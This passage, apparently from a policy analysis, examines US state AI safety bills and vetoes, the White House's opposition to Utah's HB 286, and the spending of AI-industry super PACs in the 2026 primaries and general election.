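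These state-level results are fragile. Only 27 of the 181 bills in the study became law, fewer than two for each of the model's roughly 15 explanatory variables. The model also uses the national inflation rate, which is the same for every state in a given year, so the apparent effect of inflation could come from anything else that changed between years. The study period ends just before ChatGPT appeared.

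Research on more recent bills uses qualitative comparative analysis, which looks for combinations of conditions that tend to accompany an outcome. *Why AI policy thrives in some states and fades in others* (Denford, Dawson and colleagues, 2026) found that younger, richer and Democratic-leaning states introduced the most AI bills. *Analyzing the passage of state-level AI bills* (Denford, Dawson and colleagues, 2026) examined which conditions accompanied passage among 386 bills. Bills on how government manages AI passed most often, at 39 percent. Bills tended not to pass in one group of rich, Democratic-leaning states, and the researchers speculate that powerful technology companies there persuade legislators to stall.

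That would support the donors' account, but the study didn't measure lobbying or donations. Its six conditions also allow 64 combinations if each is treated as either high or low. With only 50 states, many combinations have one state or none. California and New York, the obvious examples of rich Democratic states with large technology industries, are also the two states that enacted frontier safety laws in 2025.

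Jacobson and colleagues followed four bills through hearings and floor debates, which shows more about how votes become partisan. In Idaho in 2019, a Republican proposed requiring software that assesses defendants before trial to be free of bias. Opponents called the bill a solution in search of a problem. The sponsor dropped that requirement but kept a rule opening the software to public inspection, and the legislature passed the bill unanimously. In Colorado in 2021, ten insurance associations testified against a bill on discrimination in AI-assisted insurance pricing, while twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups supported it. The bill passed on a party-line vote. A year later, six academics testified for limits on facial recognition, and some of the Republicans who had opposed the insurance bill voted for the limits.

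The two Colorado bills differed in both subject and witnesses, so it is unclear which difference mattered more. Still, the pattern suggests that frontier safety bills should attract votes from both parties, since they mostly require disclosure and rarely mention race or discrimination.

Some statistical studies also wrongly treat each state's decision as independent. Legislators often borrow wording from one another, which is why the ACLU, a civil liberties group, and CNTR, a research centre at Brown University, compared the text of 1,804 state and federal bills (ACLU and CNTR, 2026). Most of the 14 chatbot laws of 2026 build on the two that California and New York passed in 2025, so they aren't 14 independent measures of local opinion.

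Tech Policy Press found that legislatures with more staff and longer sessions introduced more AI bills, especially under Democratic control. Similarly, Schiff and Schiff found that legislators with more support engaged more with the researchers' e-mails. According to *Regulating AI* (2026), 31 states have assigned a committee to study AI, and an earlier study linked such committees to consumer-protection laws. But a legislature that already wants to regulate AI is more likely to set up a committee, so the committees may not have caused the laws.

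None of these studies measured what voters in each state or district thought about AI. They show how party, wealth and staff relate to legislation, but they barely test whether voters' opinions affect it.

### California's vetoed bill

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The bill would have required companies that spent $100 million training a model, or $10 million modifying one, to test whether the model could enable critical harm, such as an attack on infrastructure (CalMatters, 2024). Developers would also have had to hire outside auditors and, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI safety bill passes California Legislature* (2024), send safety plans to the attorney general, who could have held them liable if models they controlled caused harm.

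The California Senate passed the bill 32–1 in May. Its opponents organised over the summer. The website that Andreessen Horowitz paid for warned about China, and The Star's *Contentious California AI bill passes legislature, awaits governor's signature* (2024) reported that Google, OpenAI and Meta sent Wiener letters of concern. Former US House Speaker Nancy Pelosi called the bill "ill-informed". Wiener weakened it on 15 August. He dropped the penalty for perjury and a planned state agency, the Frontier Model Division, according to Bustamante's *California Governor vetoes AI safety bill* (2024). When the weaker bill returned to the Senate, it passed 30–9.

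The number of senators voting no rose from one in May to nine in August, even though the bill had become easier on companies. Seven of the 40 seats went without a recorded vote in May, compared with one in August. Much of the August opposition may therefore have already existed in May among senators who did not vote, and the summer's campaign may have given them a reason to vote no.

The Assembly vote on 28 August was also closer than it looks. The Los Angeles Times reported it as 41–9, CalMatters as 48–15, and Senator Wiener's office, in *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, as 49–15. The tallies probably differ because Assembly members may add or change their votes after the result is clear. A bill needs 41 votes to pass the 80-member chamber. SB 1047 seems to have reached 41, with seven or eight members adding their votes once its passage was assured. About 16 members never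 voted. Even 49 votes is only 61 percent of the Assembly, short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto.

Governor Gavin Newsom, a Democrat, vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September, objecting to the choice of models it covered (Foley & Lardner, 2024). He argued in his veto message that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller ones might prove just as dangerous. He also pointed out that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, but he didn't mention China. In state politics the race argument is often about rival states, since a governor has more to lose from a company moving to Texas than from a Chinese lead. OpenAI had warned Wiener that engineers and entrepreneurs would leave California.

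### What changed before Newsom signed SB 53

Exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed another Wiener bill, SB 53. It requires the largest AI companies to publish their safety protocols and report the most critical incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Awaits Newsom's Decision*, from Wiener's office, described the bill as the work of an expert group that Newsom had convened after the veto, and called the legislature's vote bipartisan.

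Public opinion can't explain why Newsom vetoed SB 1047 but later signed SB 53. Just before the veto, 62 percent of likely voters supported SB 1047 in a poll that Dean Ball helped write. If Newsom had followed the majority, he would have signed both bills. But opinion may have influenced what he did after the veto, since vetoing a popular bill gives a governor a reason to offer a replacement.

Newsom's stated objection to SB 1047 also doesn't explain why he vetoed that bill but signed SB 53. SB 53 also applies only to the largest models, which was the gap he objected to. Perhaps he thought the gap mattered less in a law that required less.

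The rules changed a great deal. SB 53 does not require tests or create new liability for catastrophic harm, and lawmakers removed a requirement for outside audits before passing it. The leading labs were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, so the law mostly required them to continue.

The companies' positions also changed, though less uniformly. Anthropic had said that the benefits of the amended SB 1047 probably outweighed its costs, and it endorsed SB 53. OpenAI still asked Newsom to accept compliance with federal or European rules in place of California's. Since companies objected less partly because the bill required less, it is hard to say whether Newsom was responding to the bill's text or to the companies' positions. To separate the two effects, a researcher would need two similar bills that companies treated differently.

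National politics also changed in the year between the two bills, as House Republicans passed the moratorium and the Senate removed it. By September 2025, a Democratic governor widely expected to run for president could present a state AI law as resistance to Trump. Brennen and colleagues call states that legislate to counter the federal government "bulwarks."

### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act by wide margins in June 2025. The bill would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul, a Democrat, at first proposed replacing most of the text with wording from California's SB 53. After months of negotiation, she signed it in December on condition that the legislature amend it, according to *US State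 AI Governance Legislation Tracker 2026* (2026). The agreed version dropped the ban on releasing dangerous models and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. It kept one rule stricter than California's. Developers must report safety incidents within 72 hours, according to Orrick's *AI Law Center* (2026), while SB 53 gives them 15 days.

Roll calls can be a misleading measure of support for AI laws. New York legislators' June 2025 votes for the RAISE Act were for a much stronger version than the state's current law, with a ban and fines that never took effect.

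Brennen and colleagues suggest that the push for a federal moratorium "kick-started" several strong bills in Democratic states, including RAISE. But RAISE's sponsors introduced it in March 2025, two months before the moratorium appeared in Congress, so at most the moratorium sped it up. Hochul signed the bill eight days after Trump's executive order against state AI laws, so the threat of lawsuits and lost broadband money didn't stop her. Her changes brought it closer to a California law that AI companies already had to obey.

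Illinois's SB 315 is modeled on California's and New York's laws but also requires large developers to pay for an independent audit every year. Edinger (2026), in *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight*, reported that the bill passed with broad support. Governor JB Pritzker, a Democrat, signed it on 6 July 2026. Dougherty (2026), in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, quoted him blaming inaction in Washington on politicians who are "captive to special interests".

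The bill that Newsom vetoed required independent audits, but the one he signed did not. Illinois made them law less than two years after the veto. There are at least two explanations. Once California and New York had required safety frameworks, an audit requirement added little, so companies had less reason to fight it. And none of the leading labs has its headquarters in Illinois, so Pritzker had less reason than Newsom to fear that they would leave. Both explanations concern the political risk to the governor rather than a change in public opinion, since voters seem to have favoured such rules throughout.

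| Bill | In the legislature | Main duties | Governor or White House | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Passed, with 48 or 49 of 80 Assembly votes | Testing, audits, liability | Newsom objected to its coverage | Veto, September 2024 |
| California SB 53 | Passed; sponsor called the vote bipartisan | Published safety plans, incident reports, whistleblower protection | Newsom's expert group shaped it | Law, September 2025 |
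| New York RAISE Act | Passed by wide margins | As passed: also a ban on unreasonably risky models | Hochul removed the ban and cut the fines | Law, December 2025 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Passed with broad support | Safety plans, incident reports, annual independent audits | Pritzker supported it | Law, July 2026 |
| Utah HB 286 | House debate, no final vote | Published safety and child-protection plans, incident reports, whistleblower protection | White House opposed it | Died, March 2026 |

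### Utah and the White House

Doug Fiefia, a Republican member of Utah's House, proposed HB 286 in early 2026. It would have required frontier AI companies to publish safety and child-protection plans, according to Axios' *White House pressures Utah lawmaker to kill AI transparency bill* (2026). It also covered incident reports and whistleblowers. It would have created no new agency and given private citizens no right to sue, as Washington Examiner's *Why is the White House trying to kill common-sense AI legislation* (2026) pointed out. Apart from the child-protection plans, the bill was close to SB 53, but it had a Republican sponsor in a Republican state.

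On 12 February the White House sent Utah's Senate majority leader a one-sentence memo, *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026). In it the administration said it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which it called "unfixable" and contrary to its AI agenda, without naming any provision. According to Model Republic's *Utah's AI bill is everything David Sacks asked for*, a commentary critical of Sacks, officials had also been urging Fiefia to drop the bill and telling him that no change would satisfy them.

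In the floor debate, Fiefia told the House about a teenager who he said had learned from a chatbot how to end his life. He said the company had "rushed out" the chatbot "to beat a competitor two weeks early". Fiefia cited this race between companies as a reason for rules, whereas Washington politicians cite a race to argue against them. Utah Public Radio (2026) reported that the House majority leader, Casey Snider, also a Republican, had the bill set aside and that it never received a final vote. Melissa McKay of the Child First Policy Center, who supported the bill, told Axios that the memo had caused enough "confusion and conflicting opinions to doom it".

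She may be right, but her group had lost and had an interest in blaming outsiders. Some Utah Republicans may have disliked the bill anyway and welcomed an excuse to drop it. A roll call might have helped settle this, but the bill was set aside without one. Other Utah bills on chatbots and deepfakes kept advancing, according to News From The States. This fits Brennen's view that the White House affected which subjects states took up more than how many laws they passed.

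The administration usually defends preemption by attacking Democratic states. *Patchwork or Consensus* (Hayden, 2026), a report for the Institute for Family Studies, notes that the administration justified its March 2026 framework by pointing to "woke" laws such as Colorado's and New York's. Yet it first intervened heavily in Utah, as an opinion piece in Deseret News (2026) complained. The choice makes tactical sense because Republican legislators are the ones a Republican president can influence. But it fits poorly with the usual claim that fifty conflicting rulebooks would hold the US back in its race with China, since Utah's HB 286 largely repeated duties that companies already had in California.

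Republican governors were harder to sway. Utah's Spencer Cox argued publicly that states should lead on AI policy a week after the memo, according to KUER's *Trump is pressuring Utah on an AI bill* (2026). In Florida, Governor Ron DeSantis proposed AI rules for the 2026 session and insisted that states could still regulate AI after Trump's order. Neither governor faced re-election that year, so Trump had less leverage over them than over legislators.

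In Toscano and Stone's experiment, support for limiting state regulation hurt Republican candidates in the states Trump had won most heavily. If Utah's voters resemble those in the experiment, the state's House leaders took a small electoral risk by shelving HB 286, but they evidently feared a quarrel with the White House more. Parents' groups had written to the governor and legislative leaders in favour of the bill, and campaigners had paid for billboards attacking Sacks.

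### Who yielded, and to whom

In these cases, opponents pressured whoever could most easily stop or weaken a bill. In California, companies would have had to win over dozens of Democratic legislators, but only one governor. New York was similar. In Maine, too, legislators passed a moratorium on data centres and the Democratic governor, Janet Mills, vetoed it. In Utah, by contrast, the governor defended the state's right to pass a bill, while the House's Republican leaders could quietly shelve it.

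Legislators of both parties, as well as governors, have sometimes weakened AI regulation. Colorado's Democratic-led legislature cut back its own AI law. In Texas, a Republican state, legislators removed many of the duties on private companies from an AI bill known as TRAIGA before passing it in 2025.

Wide margins also make legislators look more committed than they are. A member who expects the governor to veto or rewrite a bill can vote yes, please voters and safety groups, and leave the governor to deal with the companies. California's legislature hasn't overridden a veto in more than forty years. Votes on SB 53 are perhaps more informative, because its supporters could expect it to become law, but it was also a much easier bill to support.

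There is little direct evidence that money changed any of these outcomes. Companies wrote letters and lobbied, and Newsom and Hochul's decisions matched their preferences, but the governors would have made the same decisions if they honestly feared losing jobs and tax revenue. Tech-industry super PACs became a larger threat after these votes, including to Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who sponsored RAISE and then ran for Congress.

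There is even less evidence that the race argument affected state bills. Opponents used it publicly against SB 1047, but Newsom gave other reasons for his veto. The White House opposed Utah's HB 286 without giving an argument, so the legislators who shelved it were probably responding to the president's authority. Pritzker and Hochul signed their laws while Trump was making the race argument as forcefully as anyone had.

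The cases are also a selected group, because legislative leaders let a bill reach the floor when they expect it to pass. The recorded votes therefore come mostly from states where safety rules were already popular among politicians. In the many states where a frontier bill died in committee or was never introduced, there are no floor votes from which to infer what legislators' voters, donors or party leaders wanted.

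### The letter from all fifty states

State lawmakers were much more united about their own power to legislate. On 3 June 2025, while the Senate was considering the moratorium, 260 of them sent Congress a letter opposing it. They were 130 Republicans, 129 Democrats and one independent, and came from all 50 states, according to Pluribus News' *State lawmakers urge Congress to reject AI regulation moratorium*. Brandon Guffey, a Republican representative from South Carolina, and Liz Larson, a Democratic senator from South Dakota, led the effort. The signatories wrote that the moratorium would "cut short democratic discussion of AI policy in the states" (quoted in Data Privacy and Security Insider, 2025).

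The even split between the parties is striking, but it is partly due to the people who write such letters, who try to balance the parties. About 3.5 percent of the country's 7,355 state legislators signed the letter, including roughly 3.3 percent of Republicans and 3.9 percent of Democrats. The rest may have agreed, disagreed or never seen it. The Republicans who signed publicly opposed a provision that their party's leaders in Congress supported, though few of them had to defend that position for long because the Senate voted to remove the provision four weeks later.

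State legislators can oppose federal preemption without wanting strict AI rules, because preemption takes away their power either way. StateScoop's *Coalition of state lawmakers again urges Congress to reject AI preemption proposal* reported that in June 2026 a coalition of state lawmakers wrote to Congress again, this time to oppose Obernolte and Trahan's draft bill, even though the draft included federal safety duties.

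## Campaign money and the 2026 elections

In August 2025, a month after the Senate removed the moratorium, technology investors and executives launched Leading the Future, a super PAC that supports candidates who favour light AI rules. Supporters of stronger safeguards launched a rival network, Public First, a few months later. AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats (Stan, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, 2026). The 2026 campaign is an obvious place to look for signs that donors shape what legislators do about AI.

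### Two networks and their donors

Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, whose investment firm paid for the website against SB 1047, each gave Leading the Future $25 million. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna were also among the largest donors. CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026) also lists Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the data company Palantir, the investor Ron Conway and the AI company Perplexity. The donors named in these reports include OpenAI's president and investors but not OpenAI itself, although headlines often treat Leading the Future as the company's super PAC.

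Public First's money is harder to trace because its main organisation, Public First Action, is a nonprofit that doesn't have to publish its donors. Brad Carson, who helps lead it and also runs Americans for Responsible Innovation, told CNBC that employees of OpenAI, Google and X had given money. Anthropic announced a $20 million gift in February 2026 and barred the group from spending it on elections, but having that money for public education lets the group spend more of its other money on campaigns. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million himself.

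The fundraising figures in the table come from the networks themselves, as reported by CNBC and Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Main known donors | Andreessen, Horowitz, the Brockmans | Anthropic (not for elections), Amodei |
| Money raised | More than $140 million by April 2026, with affiliates | $80 million by the end of June 2026 |
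| Super PAC for Republicans | American Mission | Defending Our Values |
| Super PAC for Democrats | Think Big | Jobs and Democracy |
| Preemption | Wants one national framework | Opposes it without strong federal rules |

The networks agree on more than their fights suggest. CNBC found that both support some guardrails, including protection for children online. Josh Vlasto, who helps lead Leading the Future, denied that it opposed state laws and pointed out that it supported New York's RAISE Act, though it supports the weaker version that Governor Hochul signed. Carson said that if Congress passed a comprehensive law, preemption would be "a natural part of our constitutional order". The networks disagree mainly over how much federal regulation Congress should offer in return for overriding the states, which Republicans and Democrats in Congress have also been negotiating.

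Other donors have set up their own groups. Meta funds super PACs in Texas and California, and Google and Meta jointly back another for California's legislative races. David Sacks supports Innovation Council Action, a nonprofit that planned to score lawmakers on their support for Trump's AI agenda and use the scores to decide whom to help or oppose. A Republican who defied Trump on preemption could then face both hostile advertising and the president's anger, and it would be very hard to separate the donors' influence from Trump's.

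Lobbying continues after the election, whoever wins. KERA News' *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Meta, Google's parent Alphabet and the chipmaker Nvidia spent a combined $50.9 million on lobbying Congress in 2025, according to Issue One, a group that wants to reduce the influence of money in politics. In the first quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $1.56 million, more than four times as much as a year earlier, and OpenAI spent $1.02 million, nearly twice as much. At that rate the two labs would spend about $10 million in a year, so most of the $50.9 million must have come from the larger, older companies. Those companies also lobby on subjects such as tax and privacy, so the total overstates what companies spent on AI rules.

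### China in the networks' messages

In its mission statement, Leading the Future promises to "oppose policies that stifle innovation, enable China to gain global AI superiority" or delay AI's benefits. Its leaders argue that fast development and light regulation are crucial to beating China.

Public First makes its case on other grounds. According to the Texas Tribune (2026), the group's priorities include preserving states' power to regulate AI, protecting whistleblowers, and making developers of advanced models tell the authorities about their plans in advance. A candidate can support all of these and still agree that America should lead in AI. Amodei similarly calls for both safeguards and tighter controls on chips for China.

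According to Political Bytes (2026), a site that summarises news coverage, both networks' early adverts rarely mentioned AI and concentrated on immigration and health care. There were exceptions, such as an advert warning New Yorkers that laws like the RAISE Act would create a "chaotic patchwork of state rules". If the summary is right, the people buying the adverts, who had good reason to learn what moves voters, didn't expect the argument about the AI race with China to win votes.

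In May 2026 Taylor Lorenz reported in Wired that Build American AI, a nonprofit affiliated with Leading the Future, was paying influencers to praise American AI and warn about China's. IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat* describes two phases of the campaign. Influencers first posted cheerful content about using American AI in family life or at work. Marketing agencies then offered some creators thousands of dollars per video to say that Chinese progress could threaten American jobs, data privacy and national security. In the suggested scripts, they raised the subject while cooking or looking after children. Some creators refused because they disliked the focus on China.

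Some posts carried an advertising label but didn't make clear who was paying. This matters because the joint poll on SB 1047 suggested that people respond differently to an argument depending on who makes it. Viewers might distrust a warning about China from a billionaire AI investor but accept it from a parent they have followed for years. The accounts of Wired's report don't include a measure of how many viewers changed their minds. *From dark money campaigns to official narratives* (2026), published by the Chinese state outlet People's Daily Online, presented the story as evidence that Americans were hyping a Chinese AI threat.

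In November, the watchdog site Model Republic reported on a larger set of campaigns in *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, which identifies more than 80 influencers on X who were probably paid to promote articles. Some of the articles attacked "AI doomers" and others defended chip sales to China. The payments are largely inferred, because most posts didn't disclose a sponsor. One post named Build American AI, and other campaigns had links to Innovation Council Action. If Model Republic is right, some influencers were paid to warn Americans about Chinese AI while others were paid to defend selling China the chips it needs to build it.

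### New York's 12th district

The most expensive AI contest of 2026 was the June Democratic primary for a retiring congressman's safe seat in Manhattan. According to Sledge's analysis of federal filings, the two networks spent $21.3 million for or against Alex Bores, who had led the campaign for the RAISE Act in the state assembly. Micah Lasher, another assemblyman, beat him with 39 percent of the vote.

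Bores lost even though most of the AI money in the race supported him. Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, counted $19 million from groups supporting Bores and $8 million from Leading the Future against him. Rogelberg's total is higher than Sledge's, probably because it includes other pro-Bores groups, such as crypto billionaire Chris Larsen's You Can Push Back, which spent $3.3 million. Former mayor Michael Bloomberg also put $10 million toward supporting Lasher, which brings the total against Bores to about $18 million, close to the $19 million supporting him.

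Safety advocates think the attacks helped Bores. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group that supports AI safety laws, said in Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future intervened. He said the backlash brought Bores within a few thousand votes of winning. The backlash may have helped, but Bores also had a very large advertising budget, and little-known candidates often gain support as a campaign goes on.

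Bores's defeat also doesn't show that voters rejected AI regulation. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a moratorium on building data centres, and in his victory speech he told both AI companies that he wouldn't be "taking my cues from either of you". Voters were choosing between two supporters of the same law, in the district with the highest income per person in the country.

Leading the Future's choice of target suggests what its donors were trying to discourage. It spent about $8 million against Bores, who had led the push for the stronger version of the bill, but nothing substantial against Lasher, who had co-sponsored it. A legislator in another state might conclude that co-sponsoring a safety bill is fairly safe but that leading one could draw heavy opposition spending. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that such spending is partly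 a signal to other politicians. By his account, Public First was sending the opposite signal, that a legislator who leads on regulation can count on its support.

### Primaries and safe seats

Leading the Future got better results elsewhere, particularly in Republican primaries. All three Republicans it backed in Texas and North Carolina in March won, and in Georgia it spent $1.1 million helping two Republicans win nominations for safe seats, according to Axios' *OpenAI-linked PAC doubles down in Kentucky*. Among the Democrats it backed in Illinois that March, Jesse Jackson Jr. lost and Melissa Bean won.

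One plausible reason Republican primaries were easier is that Republican voters are less worried about AI than Democrats. Leading the Future's own poll found that 60 percent of Republicans had a positive view of AI's effects, compared with 52 percent of all voters. Another is that campaign groups wrote to Democratic candidates urging them to refuse the network's help. But the difference between the parties rests on very few cases. By early July, Jackson was the only candidate supported by Leading the Future who had lost a primary, so a few hundred or a few thousand votes in one Illinois district could have erased the pattern.

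The network also backed candidates who were likely to win anyway. In spring 2026 it announced support for three Republicans in reliably Republican districts, and Fox News noted that Trump had already endorsed two of them. If those two won their primaries, Trump's endorsement would explain their wins at least as well as the adverts would.

By July, 25 of the 26 Leading the Future candidates whose primaries were over had won, as had Public First's candidates in 10 of 11 races. The two networks disagree about regulation, so voters can't have been rewarding the same position on AI in both sets of races. It is much more likely that both networks mostly backed candidates who were already favoured to win.

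Some races were close enough for money to matter. Public First spent $1.6 million supporting Valerie Foushee, a Democratic congresswoman in North Carolina, who led by little more than 1,000 votes as her primary headed for a recount, according to Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026). She would quite possibly have lost without the help, which would make her the clearest example of AI money keeping an ally in office, although this can't be confirmed.

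Molly White, who tracks technology companies' campaign spending, calls supporting candidates who are almost certain to win a "back the winners" strategy. Her most striking example in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) comes from the cryptocurrency industry, whose methods the AI networks copied. A spokesman for Fairshake, the main crypto network, claimed success in 86 of 93 races. White found that the candidates it backed had won all 74 races in which they were favourites but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

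On election night, White showed in *Election results* that crypto and AI groups had achieved their goal in the primaries for 80 of 88 seats, or 91 percent. Only 72 percent of their primary money had gone to the winning side, because they had spent small sums on many easy races and large sums on a few that they might lose.

Backing a candidate who is certain to win may still gain a donor a friendly hearing, as in Kalla and Broockman's experiment, even if it doesn't change the result. But the candidate's win isn't evidence that voters liked the donor's position.

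### The general election

AI super PACs largely avoided the contests that decided control of Congress. A few days before the election, Sledge found that only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly on safe seats.

White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, reported that crypto and AI groups had backed the losing side in nine of the twelve competitive races called by the morning after the election. The groups had spent $74.7 million on the losing side in those races and $28.3 million on the winning side.

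Most of that money had little to do with AI. Crypto groups spent more than $64 million in Ohio alone, trying to keep Democrat Sherrod Brown from winning a Senate seat. The table lists the nine called races in which White recorded money from AI groups, including money spent in the primaries.

| Race | Money from AI groups | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | $4.1 million for Darline Graham (R) | Annie Andrews (D) |
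| Michigan, Senate | Just over $1 million for Mike Rogers (R) | Abdul El-Sayed (D) |
| Alabama, 2nd district | $960,000 for Rhett Marques (R), primary | Shomari Figures (D) |
| Maine, Senate | $810,000 for Susan Collins (R) | Troy Jackson (D) |
| Iowa, Senate | $171,000 for Ashley Hinson (R) | Josh Turek (D) |
| Kansas, Senate | $81,000 for Roger Marshall (R) | Adam Hamilton (D) |
| North Carolina, 1st district | $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (R), primary; $612,000 against her later | Don Davis (D) |
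| Colorado, 8th district | $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R); $977,000 for Manny Rutinel (D), primary | Manny Rutinel (D) |
| Nebraska, Senate | $263,000 for Pete Ricketts (R), primary | Pete Ricketts (R) |

Democrats won eight of these nine races. The exception was Nebraska, where a Republican ran against an independent. Democrats also won the three called races with crypto money alone, in Ohio, Texas and Wisconsin. The Democrat therefore won all eleven races between a Democrat and a Republican, whichever side the donors supported, so the money does not help predict the winners of these races once the candidates' parties are known.

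A national Democratic wave explains this well. Five weeks before the election, voters preferred a Democratic House to a Republican one by 51 to 39 percent, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026). Most of the AI money in competitive races supported Republicans, and most Republicans in those races lost.

The wave also hides any effect the money had. Suppose a Republican would win a district by 4 points in a normal year, and the national swing moves the result 8 points towards the Democrats. If the donors' adverts add 1 point to the Republican's margin, the Republican loses by 3 points instead of 4. The donors appear to have failed, though their adverts worked as well as adverts usually do. In another year, the same 1-point effect could decide a close race and make the donors look powerful.

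A better test would compare Republicans who received AI money with similar Republicans who didn't, adjusting for how each district usually votes. Even that comparison could mislead, because the networks chose whom to help, perhaps using private polling about which candidates were in trouble.

Several losing Republicans had moved towards voters on AI. Rogers and Collins had urged caution, and Evans and Ohio's Jon Husted had pushed the data-centre bill. Caution about AI could have gained each of them a point and still left them short, so their defeats don't show that it was useless.

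The crypto and AI networks both described the results in ways that suited them. Fairshake advertised its success rate of about 92 percent. Public First called the outcome "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", but Fortune found that most Republicans backed by either AI camp had lost, including some Public First had supported. In October, before these results, Sam Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

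Data centres may have affected some of these contests more than campaign money did. In South Carolina, Andrews attacked her opponent as "Data Center Darline", and Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, credits anger over data centres with helping Democrats in key races. Voters also rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, Stan reported. These measures are better evidence of opinion than any race between candidates, because people voted on data centres directly and without party labels. Still, such votes tend to be organised where opposition is already strong, and someone who opposes a nearby data centre because of its noise and power use may have no view on testing frontier models.

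In Utah's June primaries, Republican voters chose both a congressman who made the national-security case for data centres and a state Senate candidate who had defied the president over AI rules. Congressman Blake Moore emphasised national security when his challenger attacked him over a huge proposed data-centre site, though he also called for local communities to have a say over water. Doug Fiefia, whose AI bill the White House had helped to stop, won his state Senate race after campaigning against AI super PACs.

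### What voters preferred and what they voted on

In the same Quinnipiac poll, 71 percent of registered voters said they preferred candidates who supported stricter AI guardrails. This shows which position voters favor when asked about AI, but not whether the issue would change their vote.

Issue rankings suggest that AI wouldn't decide most people's votes. Blue Rose Research asked more than 6,000 people about 39 issues, and AI came 29th, though its importance had risen the most. By September, another ranking put it 22nd. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) concluded in July that candidates weren't yet clearly winning or losing on AI alone.

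A large majority can have only a small effect on an election if few people vote on the issue. As a rough calculation, suppose 5 percent of voters choose a candidate because of AI, and they split 71 to 29 for the one who wants guardrails. If they would otherwise have split evenly, that candidate's lead grows by 5 × (0.71 − 0.29), or about 2 points. That is enough to matter in a close race but would be hard to notice in most others. When both candidates want guardrails, as in Manhattan, neither gains votes this way.

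The calculation also suggests why politicians pay so much attention to an issue that voters rank low. If AI doubled in importance, so that it decided 10 percent of votes, the same split would be worth 4 points, and more in a district where opinion was more lopsided. A candidate deciding what to say about AI in 2028 has reason to care about the trend as well as the current ranking.

Polls disagree about which party voters trust on AI. Quinnipiac found Democrats ahead by 42 to 29 percent. Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats*, based on a survey of 1,074 likely voters in mid-September 2026, also found a significant advantage for Democrats. In the same survey, 64 percent wanted the government to regulate AI. In a New York Times/Siena poll, however, slightly more voters trusted Republicans.

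Weak opinions explain part of the conflict between the polls. In Quinnipiac's poll, 16 percent offered no opinion on which party would handle AI better, compared with 4 to 6 percent on each of the six other issues, and another 13 percent volunteered that there was no difference. But if Quinnipiac had pressed all of those people to choose, they would have had to favour Republicans by nearly three to one to erase the Democrats' lead. Differences in wording, timing or sample probably matter too. Two September polls with Democrats well ahead are stronger evidence than one with a narrow Republican lead, but neither party can safely claim AI as its own issue.

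Even the Democratic lead may not be about AI. It was 13 points in Quinnipiac's poll, almost the same as the party's 12-point lead for control of the House, so many voters may just have named the party they already preferred. The president had made the race argument most loudly, but only 34 percent of voters approved of his China policy, and 53 percent disapproved.

### Whether the money changed positions

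Donors can influence AI policy by changing how sitting members vote, electing people who already agree with them, or scaring legislators out of proposing rules. The evidence for each is quite different, and election results are relevant mostly to the second.

Paul Jorgensen, who studies campaign finance at the University of Texas Rio Grande Valley, told the Texas Tribune that the money "will certainly have an effect on how members of Congress vote". So far there are few votes to test his forecast against. The Senate removed the moratorium a month before Leading the Future existed, and in 2026 neither chamber held a roll call on preemption or on the safety of frontier models.

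When such votes take place, a correlation between AI money and pro-industry votes won't be enough to show that the money influenced members, because donors tend to support people who already agree with them. Leading the Future announced $750,000 for Andy Barr's Senate campaign in Kentucky, for example, but Barr, a coal-state congressman, had his own reasons to invoke the race with China. Researchers would learn more from members who changed their position after money arrived, or after a super PAC attacked a neighbouring member.

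The best-known changes of position in 2026 went against Leading the Future's aims. Rogers and Collins turned cautious in September, after the network and its allies had spent tens of millions of dollars, though by then the labs' leaders wanted a slowdown too. Leading the Future had begun to talk about "strong and smart guardrails", which suggests its leaders didn't think open hostility to regulation would help their candidates.

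The crypto industry's experience gives AI donors some reason for hope. Fairshake spent heavily in 2024, when Brown lost his seat in Ohio, and Congress later passed a law on stablecoins, which are digital tokens tied to the value of a currency. CNBC treats the AI networks as following the same plan. But few voters had firm views on stablecoins, so legislators could please donors at little risk. Large majorities want AI regulated, so doing the same for AI donors would be riskier if voters noticed. Brown's return to the Senate, despite the crypto industry's largest-ever spending on a single race, also weakens the threat Fairshake relied on.

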